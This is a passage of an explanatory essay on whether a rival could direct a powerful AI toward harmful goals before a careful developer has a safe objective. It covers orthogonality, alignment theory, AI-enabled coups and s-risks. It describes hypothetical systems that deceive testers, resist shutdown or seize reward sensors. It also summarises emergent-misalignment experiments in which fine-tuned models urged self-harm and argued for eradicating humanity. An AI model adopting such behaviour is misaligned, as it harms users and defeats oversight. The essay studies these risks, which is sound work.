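# When another actor can direct a powerful AI at harmful goals before a safe objective is ready

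## The scenario and its four premises

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue goals people would endorse. Much of the writing in the field is about whether a single developer's system will do what the developer intended. A smaller part adds a second developer. The first has a very capable system, or expects one soon, and holds it back because nobody there has worked out what it would be safe to tell it to do. The second has an equally capable system and does not hold it back. If the second developer uses its system for something terrible, the first developer's caution may have achieved very little.

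Suppose a laboratory finishes a system that outperforms human experts at research, engineering, planning and persuasion, and that does what its operators ask in every test they can devise. The staff could ask it for something very large, such as a lasting peace, but whenever they write such a request down, someone finds a disastrous way to fulfil it. For example, the system might secure peace by leaving people unable to do much of anything. So they give it small jobs, keep it off the open internet, and look for an objective they would trust it to pursue at full strength, which they expect to take three years. Fourteen months later, a second laboratory, which has read the same research and hired some of the same people, finishes a system about as good. Its director wants his own faction to rule his country, and later its neighbours, with no possibility of removal, and that is easy to ask for.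 When the first laboratory finds out some weeks later, it has an equally capable system but still has no large objective it dares to give it.

The first laboratory represents the careful project, a developer that holds its system back until it has an objective it believes is safe. The second represents the other actor, any party with a comparable system that does not wait. Malice is only one reason for not waiting. The director could have been an ambitious man with a kinder plan, or someone who never considered what might go wrong.

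### The argument

Three more terms are useful. A target is whatever a system's operator tells it to bring about, good or bad. A system is steerable if it reliably pursues whatever target its operator sets. A safe objective is a target whose pursuit by a very capable system would leave humanity in an acceptable state. The story then comes down to four premises:

1. Somebody can steer a powerful AI before anyone knows a safe objective.
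2. Another actor gets a comparable system during that time.
3. At least one such actor would choose a much worse target than the careful project would.
4. The others could not stop or undo the result.

The time available to the careful project therefore depends on the least careful capable party, however difficult the project's own work is. If finding a safe objective takes ten years and the first reckless rival arrives in two, the project has only two years.

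Under Premise 1, somebody can steer such a system before anybody knows of a safe objective to give it. Premise 2 compares the window between those two points with the lead, the time between one developer reaching a capability and the next one reaching it. Whether a lead is long enough depends on the length of the window, so a five-year lead is ample if the safe objective takes two more years to find but too short if it takes ten.

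Premise 3 requires only one actor who chooses badly. It can be true even if a dozen other developers are responsible, and each additional developer makes it more likely. Premise 4 makes the outcome final. If other people could reliably shut down that actor's system within a week and repair the damage, the launch would be a crime or perhaps a war, but the careful project could continue afterwards.

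One can accept any three of these premises and reject the fourth, and people do disagree about different ones. The conclusion that the careful project faces a deadline also doesn't by itself mean that the project should launch early with whatever objective it has. That would depend on how bad the unfinished objective is compared with what the other actor would do.

Yudkowsky (2008) set out several pieces of the argument in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, before any system existed that could test them. He sorted plans for surviving AI by whether they need one competent project, good behavior from most researchers, or good behavior from everybody. A plan that relies on the majority fails if a single badly aimed system can do irreparable damage whatever the well-aimed ones do. A developer that caps its own system's abilities doesn't help either, unless the capped system can defeat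 uncapped ones or prevent people from building them. Yudkowsky thought a balance of power that required everybody to cooperate was unlikely in advance, but would be fatal if it held. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the discussion much of its vocabulary, including "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and resources large enough to dominate the world completely. Yudkowsky (2022) put numbers on the deadline in *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism posted on the forum LessWrong. In the revised copy on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he writes that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to. He doesn't explain how he arrived at these figures. He adds that if all the powerful actors hold back together, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software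 stops everywhere. He proposes a "pivotal act", a single large action with an advanced AI that stops others from building a dangerous one.

### Capability, target and the two halves of alignment

The scenario depends on a system's capabilities being separate from its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this separation the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) used the thesis to argue against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become moral on its own. They point out that intelligence doesn't make even people moral, since many are both intelligent and immoral.

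The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, not how a developer could build one with a chosen goal. That practical problem has two parts.

One half is specifying an objective that would produce what people want if a system really pursued it. Researchers call this outer alignment. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give an example of why it is hard even with excellent intentions. If the ancient Greeks had built the machines that took over the future, and had given them Greek values as a permanent final goal, we might still have slavery. Present-day values presumably contain similar mistakes that nobody can list yet, so a safe objective has to leave room for correction. Muehlhauser and Bostrom also suggest that an arbitrary goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi, might be easier to specify than what humans value.

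In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky objects to using human approval in place of a written objective, with people rating what the system does and the system learning to earn high ratings. He argues that a system can earn a high rating either by doing what the rater wanted or by deceiving or replacing the rater, and the rating alone does not show which it did.

The other half is getting the system to pursue the objective once somebody has specified it, which researchers call inner alignment. Developers train a modern AI system by scoring its outputs with a formula (the loss function) and repeatedly adjusting the system's internal numbers to improve the score, rather than by writing a goal into its code. The resulting system scored well in training, but its goal may be a good score or something else that happened to go along with one. Yudkowsky's standard illustration is human evolution. Natural selection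 scored our ancestors only on reproductive success for a very long time, yet humans invented contraception. He takes this as evidence that even heavy training on a simple and exact criterion does not make that criterion the system's goal. This is a single case, and natural selection differs from machine training in many ways. Yudkowsky knows this objection and thinks people who raise it are discounting the only example there is.

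In these terms, the careful project in the story has solved inner alignment, or enough of it, but is stuck on outer alignment. Premise 1 is that somebody could realistically know how to make a system pursue a given target while nobody knows a target worth giving it.

How long the project stays stuck depends a good deal on how strictly it defines "safe". Yudkowsky's own bar is low. He would accept a system that carries out one pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he doesn't ask for perfect agreement with human values. Someone who wants the machine to run the future indefinitely, as in the Greek example, needs a much higher standard. Two careful projects with the same technology could therefore face windows of very different lengths, and Premise 1 might be true for only one of them.

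### Whose wishes the system follows

"Aligned" can also mean aligned with different people. An intent-aligned system tries to do what its operator wants, whatever that is, so it would try to do what the director in the story wants. A value-aligned system pursues what is good for people in general, even against its operator's orders, so it would refuse him.

(Intent alignment is a little more than steerability. An operator who words a request badly is better off with a system that tries to work out what he meant than with one that reliably pursues the words. For an operator who means harm and words it well, there is no difference.)

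In the 2022 list, the closest parallel to this distinction is the contrast between a "Sovereign" and a "corrigible" system. A Sovereign would want what humanity would want on fuller reflection, so people could safely let it act even if they could not stop it. A corrigible system does not fully share our values but accepts correction and shutdown. Yudkowsky thinks neither is workable on a first attempt, because human values are too complicated to convey to a Sovereign in one go, and because almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid being switched off. He complains that people switch between the two designs and so underestimate both problems. A similar confusion is possible here. A laboratory that announces it has "solved alignment" may mean that its system obeys, and the other actor's choice of target matters because an obedient system would pursue it.

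The word "unaligned" is ambiguous in the same way, and this ambiguity affects the argument more than any other point of vocabulary. It may describe a system that does what its operator says but for which nobody has a safe objective yet. Or it may describe a system that nobody can steer, which pursues whatever goals it happened to acquire in training.

Suppose nobody can steer the director's system. He gives an instruction and gets something else, possibly the death of everyone, including his own faction. A director with good intentions would get the same result. Premise 1 is then false, and Premise 3 is irrelevant because nobody's choice of target has any effect. There is still a deadline if somebody will launch such a system and nobody can undo the launch. This is the version in Yudkowsky's list, where the recurring example of the other actor is Facebook AI Research (the research laboratory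 of the company now called Meta). He accuses the laboratory's leaders of disdaining the subject of safety, but does not accuse the laboratory of wanting to harm anyone.

The two arguments reach nearly the same conclusion but treat the other actor's motives very differently. Even a thoroughly selfish person has a reason not to launch an unsteerable system, provided he believes the warnings, but he may have every reason to launch a steerable one. Some cases fall in between, since a system might be steerable towards some targets and not others.

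### Misuse, misalignment and ordinary racing

These two dangers are usually called misuse and misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's definitions. Misuse is when a user intentionally instructs the system to take harmful actions, against the developer's intent. Misalignment is when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, with "knowingly" read broadly enough to include a bias the system absorbed in training. The paper also lists mistakes, where the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm, and structural risks, which arise between many people, organisations or systems with no single one at fault. The categories are based on what the developer needs to do. Preventing misuse requires keeping dangerous capabilities out of the hands of adversarial users, while addressing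 misalignment requires training the system better and containing it in case the training failed.

The scenario's central case fits none of DeepMind's four risk areas. The director is himself the developer, rather than a user defying one, and his system does what he intended. The harm isn't structural in DeepMind's sense either, because a change in one man's behaviour would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are not exhaustive, but this gap limits what their defences can do. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its users and restricting access all depend on a developer who wants to do these things. Protecting the model against theft helps if the director would otherwise have stolen the careful project's system, but not if he built his own. For this scenario, misuse therefore has to be defined more widely, as harm that a person intends and uses the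 system to cause, whoever built it.

Richard Ngo would drop the distinction. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that drew on his research at OpenAI, he argues that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something on its own. From then on, events look much the same as if the system had gone wrong unprompted. He proposes to speak instead of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, and says that outsiders mostly don't need to know who is in charge inside them. This seems right for somebody trying to stop the director's system in its third week. It is less helpful for the argument above, because Premise 1 is that the human is in charge, and the other actor's motives matter only if that is true.

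Finally, the scenario differs from an ordinary race. In the ordinary race Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe, one team has confined its powerful AI, other teams are probably not far behind and may be less cautious, and governments that want to be first have a reason to favour speed over safety. Everyone in such a race might want a good result, and the danger is an accident. If a rival won without one, the careful project would lose some money and prestige, but it would be content to see the rival's system work perfectly. In this scenario, a perfectly working system is the worst kind the other actor could have, because it would carry out that actor's harmful goals.

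This changes what warnings and help can accomplish. Convincing evidence that its system will not do as it is told gives a corner-cutting rival a reason to stop. It also gives the director a reason to stop, but only until he has fixed the fault.

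## Whether a powerful AI can be directed at harm before it can be directed at good

Premise 1 claims that steering will come before a safe objective. People have long debated parts of this claim, mostly separately. Philosophers ask whether a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, and engineers ask whether anyone knows how to give a machine a particular goal. The premise also depends heavily on the claim that a terrible goal is easier to convey than a good one, which gets less attention.

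### Can great intelligence serve a terrible goal?

When Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis, he qualifies both halves of it, the level of intelligence and the final goal, with the words "more or less". *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) takes the repeated "more or less" as a sign that he meant a rule of thumb about what is possible, and splits the thesis into two forms. The weak form says that for more or less any pairing of an intelligence level with a final goal, there is some environment in which an agent could have both. The strong form says that the agent could have both in any environment.

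The strong form is harder to defend for agents that gain by changing their own goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions an agent that might rewrite itself so that it always honours contracts. Suppose a machine cares only about its own profit, in a world where others can inspect its goals and refuse to deal with a likely cheat. If it is intelligent enough, it will see that it would earn more if it cared about keeping its word, and it will make itself care, so it won't stay purely greedy for long. Cases like this depend on the environment, so they don't refute the weak form.

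For Premise 1, it is enough that one terrible goal is compatible with great capability in the world as it is, for about as long as the operator needs it. This claim falls between the weak and strong forms. The weak form is not enough, because a terrible goal that is possible only in some exotic environment harms nobody.

The usual reason for believing this much comes from David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that reason serves the passions and cannot produce a passion by itself. On this view, an intelligent machine uses its intelligence to pursue its goals, and more intelligence won't lead it to conclude that those goals are wrong.

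The psychologist Steven Pinker, among others, doubts that a machine could be intelligent enough to count as superintelligent and still misunderstand our commands. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports this objection and replies that it treats the machine too much like a person. If intelligence is skill at searching through possible actions for the few that achieve an objective, the search does not determine what the objective is. Even if Pinker is right, the risk of deliberate misuse remains, because a machine that understands what its operator means would also understand an operator who wants to cause harm.

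Müller and Cannon (2021) raised a subtler difficulty. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Those domains presumably include thinking about which goals are worth having, so such a machine might not leave its own final goal alone. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, works out how a defender of orthogonality could respond. The defender can't claim that the machine is unable to think about its goals, because that would contradict the definition, but could claim that it thinks about them and never revises them. This could be true because the machine can only judge a goal by some standard, and its standards come from the goals it already has. People who reconsider an ambition usually do so because of something else they care about,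 and a machine with one overriding goal may care about nothing else. A machine that learned from human writing might well have several half-formed goals, and reflection could shift the balance between them in a direction that is hard to predict.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that stories about machines turning the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs, so on this view intelligence comes with values already in it. Whether this applies to software that never had to survive is debatable. Even if it does, the values that came with human intelligence have regularly included a wish to rule other people, which is what the director wants, so the argument makes the paperclip scenario less likely without making conquest less likely.

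Orthogonality does not show that a terrible goal is probable. In most discussions of it that is a serious gap, because nobody wants a paperclip maximiser and one would have to arise by accident. The gap matters less in this scenario, because an actor already has the terrible goal and is looking for a system to pursue it.

### Why harm might be easier to specify

Yudkowsky's list on the MIRI website gives a slightly different version of the thesis: intelligence can in principle serve any "compact" goal. The asymmetry argument starts from the suspicion that many harmful goals are compact and the good ones aren't.

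Suppose a health ministry gives an AI system an objective that counts life expectancy and income but, by oversight, leaves out privacy. A weak system would change little. A very capable one might discover that watching everybody in their bathrooms adds two days to the average life, and it would start watching them, because privacy counts for nothing in its objective. The more options a system has, the more likely it is to find one that achieves a tiny gain by causing an enormous loss of something the objective leaves out. So a safe objective for a system at full strength has to cover, directly or by implication, nearly everything people would mind losing. It also has to weigh these things against each other roughly correctly in circumstances nobody has seen yet.

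People can't simply fill the gaps by rating the results. Yudkowsky points out in the MIRI list that raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so a system that learns to satisfy them perfectly also learns those mistakes.

Someone who wants to use a powerful AI to destroy something has an easier task than someone who wants to use it for good. They don't have to specify how much of one value to trade for another, because they don't mind losing whatever their objective leaves out. Many different outcomes count as success, partial success is often enough, and they can usually tell without close inspection whether the attempt worked.

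A toy calculation shows how a careful developer can be more reliable than a saboteur at each step and still be less likely to succeed. Say a good outcome needs twenty things to be right, and the developer has a 95% chance of specifying each one correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all twenty right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The saboteur has five ways of doing the damage, each with a 30% chance of working, and needs only one to work. If these are also independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

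The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A system that has grasped nineteen of the things people value has probably grasped the twentieth too. If the errors occur all together or not at all, the careful developer's chance of success is close to 95%.

Here is the comparison for two particular requests.

| What the developer must settle | "Make people's lives go well" | "Disable this country's power grid" |
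|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Everyone, including people not yet born and people who disagree about how to live | A known set of installations |
| What counts as success | Some mixture of health, freedom, company, achievement and much else | Most homes and businesses have no electricity |
| Side effects | Nearly all of them matter | An indifferent attacker ignores them |
| When to stop | There is no natural end | When the power is off |
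| How to check | Ask people, whom the system could flatter, mislead or drug | See whether the lights are on |
| A result that is 80% right | The missing part may be what made life worth living | Still a national emergency |

The table compares an open-ended good with a bounded harm, so the asymmetry it shows largely reflects that difference in scope rather than a difference between good and evil. The goal "Keep this country's power grid running through January" is about as short and as easy to check as its opposite, and a laboratory could reasonably give that job to a system it didn't fully trust.

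The director's wish for permanent rule is open-ended. It leaves unclear who will belong to his faction in eighty years, and whether the faction still rules if the system decides what its members want. A very capable system could satisfy the wording by keeping the members in office but permanently sedated. If the director wants anything he would recognise as ruling, he has many of the same problems as the careful project, and he is probably less likely to notice them. But he can get a long way without solving them, because a coup is largely a list of bounded jobs. Making everyone's lives go well permanently is much harder to break into such jobs.

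The tolerance for error in the right-hand column also applies only to an attacker who is indifferent to the consequences. An attacker who wants to keep the power on in his own country and avoid nuclear retaliation has to specify more of what the AI should and shouldn't do.

Finally, both requests are short in English, but the length of a request is a poor guide to how hard it is to make a system pursue it. "Power grid" and "go well" each depend on a great deal of background knowledge, and a modern language model has been trained on plenty of text about both.

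### "A suicide button"

This last point is the basis of the most serious objection to Premise 1. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the objection in *Aligned to whom?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that the question of whose values a superintelligence would have is moot, because nobody can get any particular goals into an AI. They call artificial superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp".

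Most of the reasoning behind this is in the MIRI list, and the power grid example illustrates it. Suppose the director's engineers train a system to black out a neighbouring country. They have to score something, so they score readings from sensors on the grid. Yudkowsky claims that nobody knows how to use scores, rewards or sensory inputs to make a system care about a particular thing in the world behind the readings. If the training works perfectly, the system's goal is low readings. A superintelligence with that goal has a reason to seize the sensors and get rid of anybody who might interfere with them, perhaps including the director's engineers. If the training works imperfectly, as natural selection did with us, the system's goal is something else. If the method can't instil a chosen goal, a short goal is no easier to instil than a long one.

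Someone directing a powerful AI at harm couldn't rely on testing to confirm that it had the goal he intended. Yudkowsky thinks there is no general way to verify a system's goals, since a system with the wrong goal could deliberately behave as intended. He also expects capabilities to carry over to new situations better than goals do. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. But when its goal matches the intended one in every training situation and differs elsewhere, no prediction fails, so training doesn't correct the goal. The director would then have a system that remains capable in new situations but pursues his intended goal only in the situations he checked.

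If Anyone Builds It argues that nobody who builds a superintelligence will control it, so someone who tries to direct one at harm will fail like everybody else, and the superintelligence will take over the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares also think it is dangerous to believe otherwise, because if whoever builds it first gets to choose what it does, everyone has a reason to hurry. They therefore advise world leaders to settle whether to rush ahead before discussing what a safe superintelligence would be for. They may well be right about how the belief affects governments, but this has no bearing on whether it is true.

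They don't claim that aiming a superintelligence is impossible. The same page includes a suggested target for once its creators have "some ability to aim", namely what all living people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky supposes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. So the objection is about present methods. If somebody finds a better one, it will matter whose goals the AI is given, and a safe objective may not be ready by then.

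### Obedient enough to do harm

The objection is also weak because it concerns superintelligence and goals that a system pursues to the end by itself, whereas steering comes in degrees. Suppose a system well short of superintelligence is better than any human team at breaking into computers, persuading people and planning operations, and that it accepts jobs lasting a few days and reports back. It doesn't need to deeply share the director's ambition, just as a bank clerk can do good work for decades without caring whether the bank prospers. The director only needs it to do the job he set nearly every time, while somebody watches and corrects it.

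If the system goes wrong on one job in fifty, a director running a campaign of fifty jobs can expect about one failure, which he can usually notice and retry. The careful project wants the system to pursue an open-ended objective with nobody able to intervene, so a single failure could be permanent. Both laboratories can therefore have the same system, with the same reliability, and find it good enough for the director's campaign but useless for the careful project's objective. This version of the asymmetry doesn't depend on harmful targets being simpler to describe, and it seems considerably more robust than the comparison with the power grid.

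This makes Premise 1 plausible for systems within a certain range, which are powerful enough to do enormous harm but still controllable enough for someone who tolerates a few accidents. Nobody knows how wide that range is. Yudkowsky expects fast gains in capability that break many safeguards at about the same time. If he is right, the director might have only months between a system too weak for his purposes and one he can no longer control. With slower progress, he might have many years. Better steering methods would widen the range for both him and the careful project. To rule permanently, he would eventually have to rely on a system beyond that range or manage without one.

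### What happens when developers train a model on harm

Experiments on current models give some idea of how precisely anyone can aim a system at harm. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small, specialised set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with a reply whose code had security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

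In the controls described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) includes samples of the harmful and educational data. In the harmful set, a user asks for a web form where people can enter a biography, a location and a website. In the educational set, the user asks for the same form but explains that it is for testing a security scanner and that the code will contain vulnerabilities on purpose. Writing flawed code therefore doesn't by itself produce broad misalignment, which appears when the flawed code goes to someone who didn't ask for it.

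Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They asked each version eight open-ended questions, thirty times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
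| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The insecure versions scored 21 to 52 points below their secure counterparts, but none of them showed a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge. The two Qwen models also dropped somewhat after training on good code, so part of their decline comes from fine-tuning itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When someone asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to get money quickly, it proposed robbing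 a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. With health advice, 25% bad data was enough to cause mild misalignment, while code needed 75%.

The same team then replaced the example answers with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives only a score. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers in four subjects, and it also became broadly misaligned. A score carries far less information than thousands of written answers, so they concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify". They think the model has already learned something like a villainous character from its training text, and that it takes little to bring it out. They found an internal feature that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening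 it made the misaligned versions behave better.

This evidence for the asymmetry is weaker than it first appears, because Wang and colleagues also managed to undo the damage. About 120 examples of secure code brought misalignment down to 0.1%, and correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, brought it down to 0.5%. By this measure, good behaviour is as easy to specify as bad behaviour. The repair may be slower than it looks, though. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similar recovery in Qwen2.5-14B after 40 examples, but their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. Once they evened out the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Still, training these models on one kind of good or bad behaviour seems to change others too, which counts against the toy calculation's assumption that a developer has to get twenty separate things right.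 This doesn't give the careful project its safe objective, because getting a chatbot to answer politely falls far short of specifying a goal one could trust a very capable system to pursue at full strength.

The director wants a model that harms the people he chooses, so one that becomes generally harmful, for example by telling its own users to electrocute themselves, is not much use to him. Rao and colleagues found that their misaligned models had become worse at answering innocent questions, but that their compliance with a standard set of harmful requests had not changed strongly. This looks like a small case of the suicide-button objection, where somebody trains for one harm and gets others he didn't want. Adjusting the training may not be enough to avoid it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow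 dataset and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well with less of the general damage.

In the educational control, however, models learned to write the same kind of insecure code but otherwise stayed well behaved, because the request made it legitimate. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for reward hacking, where a model in reinforcement learning finds a way to score well without doing the task. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in general, but if the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, they ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. A malicious developer could presumably do the same by telling a model throughout training that sabotage is its proper job. None of these experiments trained a model for real sabotage, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that harmful training can cause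 less general misalignment than the first results implied.

Researchers still disagree about how large and how general the effect is. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored identical answers with different judges and cut-offs and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd material, and found misalignment in 5.9% of its coherent answers after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and in 4.5% after training on toilet humour. A rate of a few per cent is therefore very weak evidence of the effect. The gaps in Costa and Vicente's table are harder to dismiss because they are differences between average scores, which don't depend on a cut-off.

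Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the model contains a villainous persona. They used the model's internal representations from before any harmful training to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the training data. After training, prompts closer to the data tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data, for instance from advice to code, while keeping the content the same cut the effect by about half on average. If they are right, answers become less harmful as questions get further from the training examples, and a developer who wanted a reliably harmful system would have to train it on something close to each kind of harm he had in mind.

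Two experiments show no clear trend in whether more capable models are more or less prone to all this, so their results can't be extrapolated to a superintelligence. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models of between 4 and 70 billion parameters on thirteen harmful datasets. For each type of bad behaviour, they divided the rise in its rate by the largest rise possible, (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, and then averaged over behaviours and datasets. The results ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The two newest models changed least, but the lowest score may be an artifact of the training method, which left parts of most of that model's layers untouched, and the researchers trained each combination only once. In Costa and Vicente's experiment, a 397-billion-parameter model ended up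 30 points below its control.

Even a clean trend would only describe how these models answer questions in a chat window. A model that recommends robbing a bank has not planned a robbery or spent a month carrying one out against people trying to stop it. Yudkowsky warns in the MIRI list that some problems of very capable systems may not appear in weaker ones, and that others may return after a first patch seemed to fix them. He is addressing people who want their systems to be safe, but the warning applies equally to a developer who has found training-prompt wording that keeps his AI saboteur loyal and is about to try it on a much more capable system.

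## Who would choose a worse target, and how much worse it could be

Premise 3 requires at least one actor with a comparable system to choose a much worse target than the careful project would. How much worse the result would be affects what the careful project should be willing to risk to prevent it. The project can be quite patient if the other actor's success would be only somewhat worse than the project's own, but almost any gamble begins to look reasonable if that success would be worse than everybody dying.

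### Extinction, dictatorship and mass suffering

Carelessness could end in extinction. For example, a company might tell a very capable system to maximise factory output without thinking to mention that people need farmland, and everyone could starve. Nobody would have wanted this or gained from it. Since nobody would be left to be happy or unhappy, extinction is a natural zero point on a single scale for comparing outcomes.

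A deliberate seizure of power could end in a permanent dictatorship. Dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, strike or change sides. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a ruler could end this dependence by replacing them with AI systems loyal to him alone. He could then replace the allies who helped him take power, and leave the systems pursuing his goals far into the future. Althaus and Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) counts permanent rule by a malevolent dictator as an existential risk even if people survive it, because it would prevent any better future. Most people might have tolerable lives under a permanent dictator who was vain but otherwise indifferent, but their lives could be much worse under a sadist, because nobody would be left to restrain him.

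The sadist's rule would also be an s-risk, a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. Somebody might cause such suffering because he thinks his victims deserve it, or because he has to carry out a threat. Say two powers each have a very capable AI, and one threatens to torture millions of people unless the other gives up some territory. The other thinks this is a bluff and refuses. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people tend to believe a fanatic's threats more readily than his promises, which makes such disputes harder to settle. If a civilisation spread across many star systems, a regime that ruled only 1% of it could still cause an astronomical amount of suffering.

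Thane Ruthenis (2022) argues in *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* that solving the technical problem of alignment could turn out worse than failing at it. If developers fail, they get a system with more or less random goals, which kills everyone quickly. If they succeed, some person or group decides the future, and Ruthenis trusts hardly anybody with that decision. Some governments would want to punish unbelievers forever or wipe out their national enemies. Even a randomly chosen pleasant person has probably never thought seriously about what the far future should contain, and Ruthenis expects that such a person, if forced to decide on the spot, would choose something worse than extinction.

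Ruthenis doesn't expect anyone to create a hell by accident. Describing a hell to a machine takes about as much information as describing a perfect world, many thousands of bits, because it is much the same description with the values reversed. A developer whose methods are too crude to specify the perfect world therefore almost certainly can't specify the hell either. Harmful targets are therefore not always easier to specify than good ones. Although a goal like blacking out a power grid may be simple to specify, the very worst outcomes are not.

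Ruthenis's argument seems right about the worst possible world, but a future could be far worse than extinction without being the worst possible. A good life needs many things to go right, and constant pain alone can ruin it. Somebody who wanted people to suffer could therefore leave most details of the future unspecified. A wider range of methods than Ruthenis allows may be good enough to cause mass suffering but not to create a good future, although somebody would still have to want to use them that way.

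The weight this possibility deserves depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a good future is worth +100 and extinction is worth 0. If a rival's success has a 90% chance of leading to a drab dictatorship worth +10 and a 10% chance of mass torture worth −1,000, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91, so extinction looks preferable. If mass torture is worth −50 instead, the expected value is +4 and extinction looks worse. People will choose very different figures because they disagree about how much happiness could make up for extreme suffering, or whether any amount could.

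The main objection to this ranking is that people who believe it may take greater risks to beat a rival. Suppose the careful project could launch today with a 20% chance of a good future and an 80% chance of killing everyone, which gives an expected value of +20. If it thinks the rival's success would be worth +30, it should wait. If it thinks the rival's success would be worth −91, it should launch, even if the chance of killing everyone were 99%. The rival's staff can do the same calculation about the careful project. In models of AI races, this aversion to the other side's success is called enmity, and it can lead to disaster even if both sides would have used their systems tolerably well.

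People are also bad at estimating how harmful a rival's success would be, which is the estimate that matters most here. Althaus and Baumann note that people are too eager to see their political opponents as malevolent and tend to overlook their own side's misdeeds. A project may be right that its rival's success would be worse than extinction, but projects will probably believe this more often than the facts justify.

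Ruthenis recommends secrecy rather than a race. Ruthenis would tell governments and the public that advanced AI is dangerous, but not that whoever controls it could choose the whole future. Ruthenis wants a small group of philosophically educated altruists, probably from Ruthenis's own community, to make that choice. Ruthenis admits to feeling like a supervillain for proposing this, and a government that read the post would not be reassured. In the comments, one reader replies that "I wouldn't abuse power" is such an old lie that we evolved to believe it ourselves. Another thinks that any moment of total control is already a failure, whoever has it.

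### Careless and ambitious actors

Carelessness is probably the most common way for an actor to be dangerous, because it requires no unusual motive. A careless developer wants something ordinary, such as profit or a cure for a disease, but misjudges what its system will do to get it. The developer may even consider itself careful. It satisfies Premise 3 only in the sense that its target is badly thought out.

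Ambitious actors are people who, like the director, want to rule. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that such a coup could happen in an established democracy. It describes three ways advanced AI would make a coup easier.

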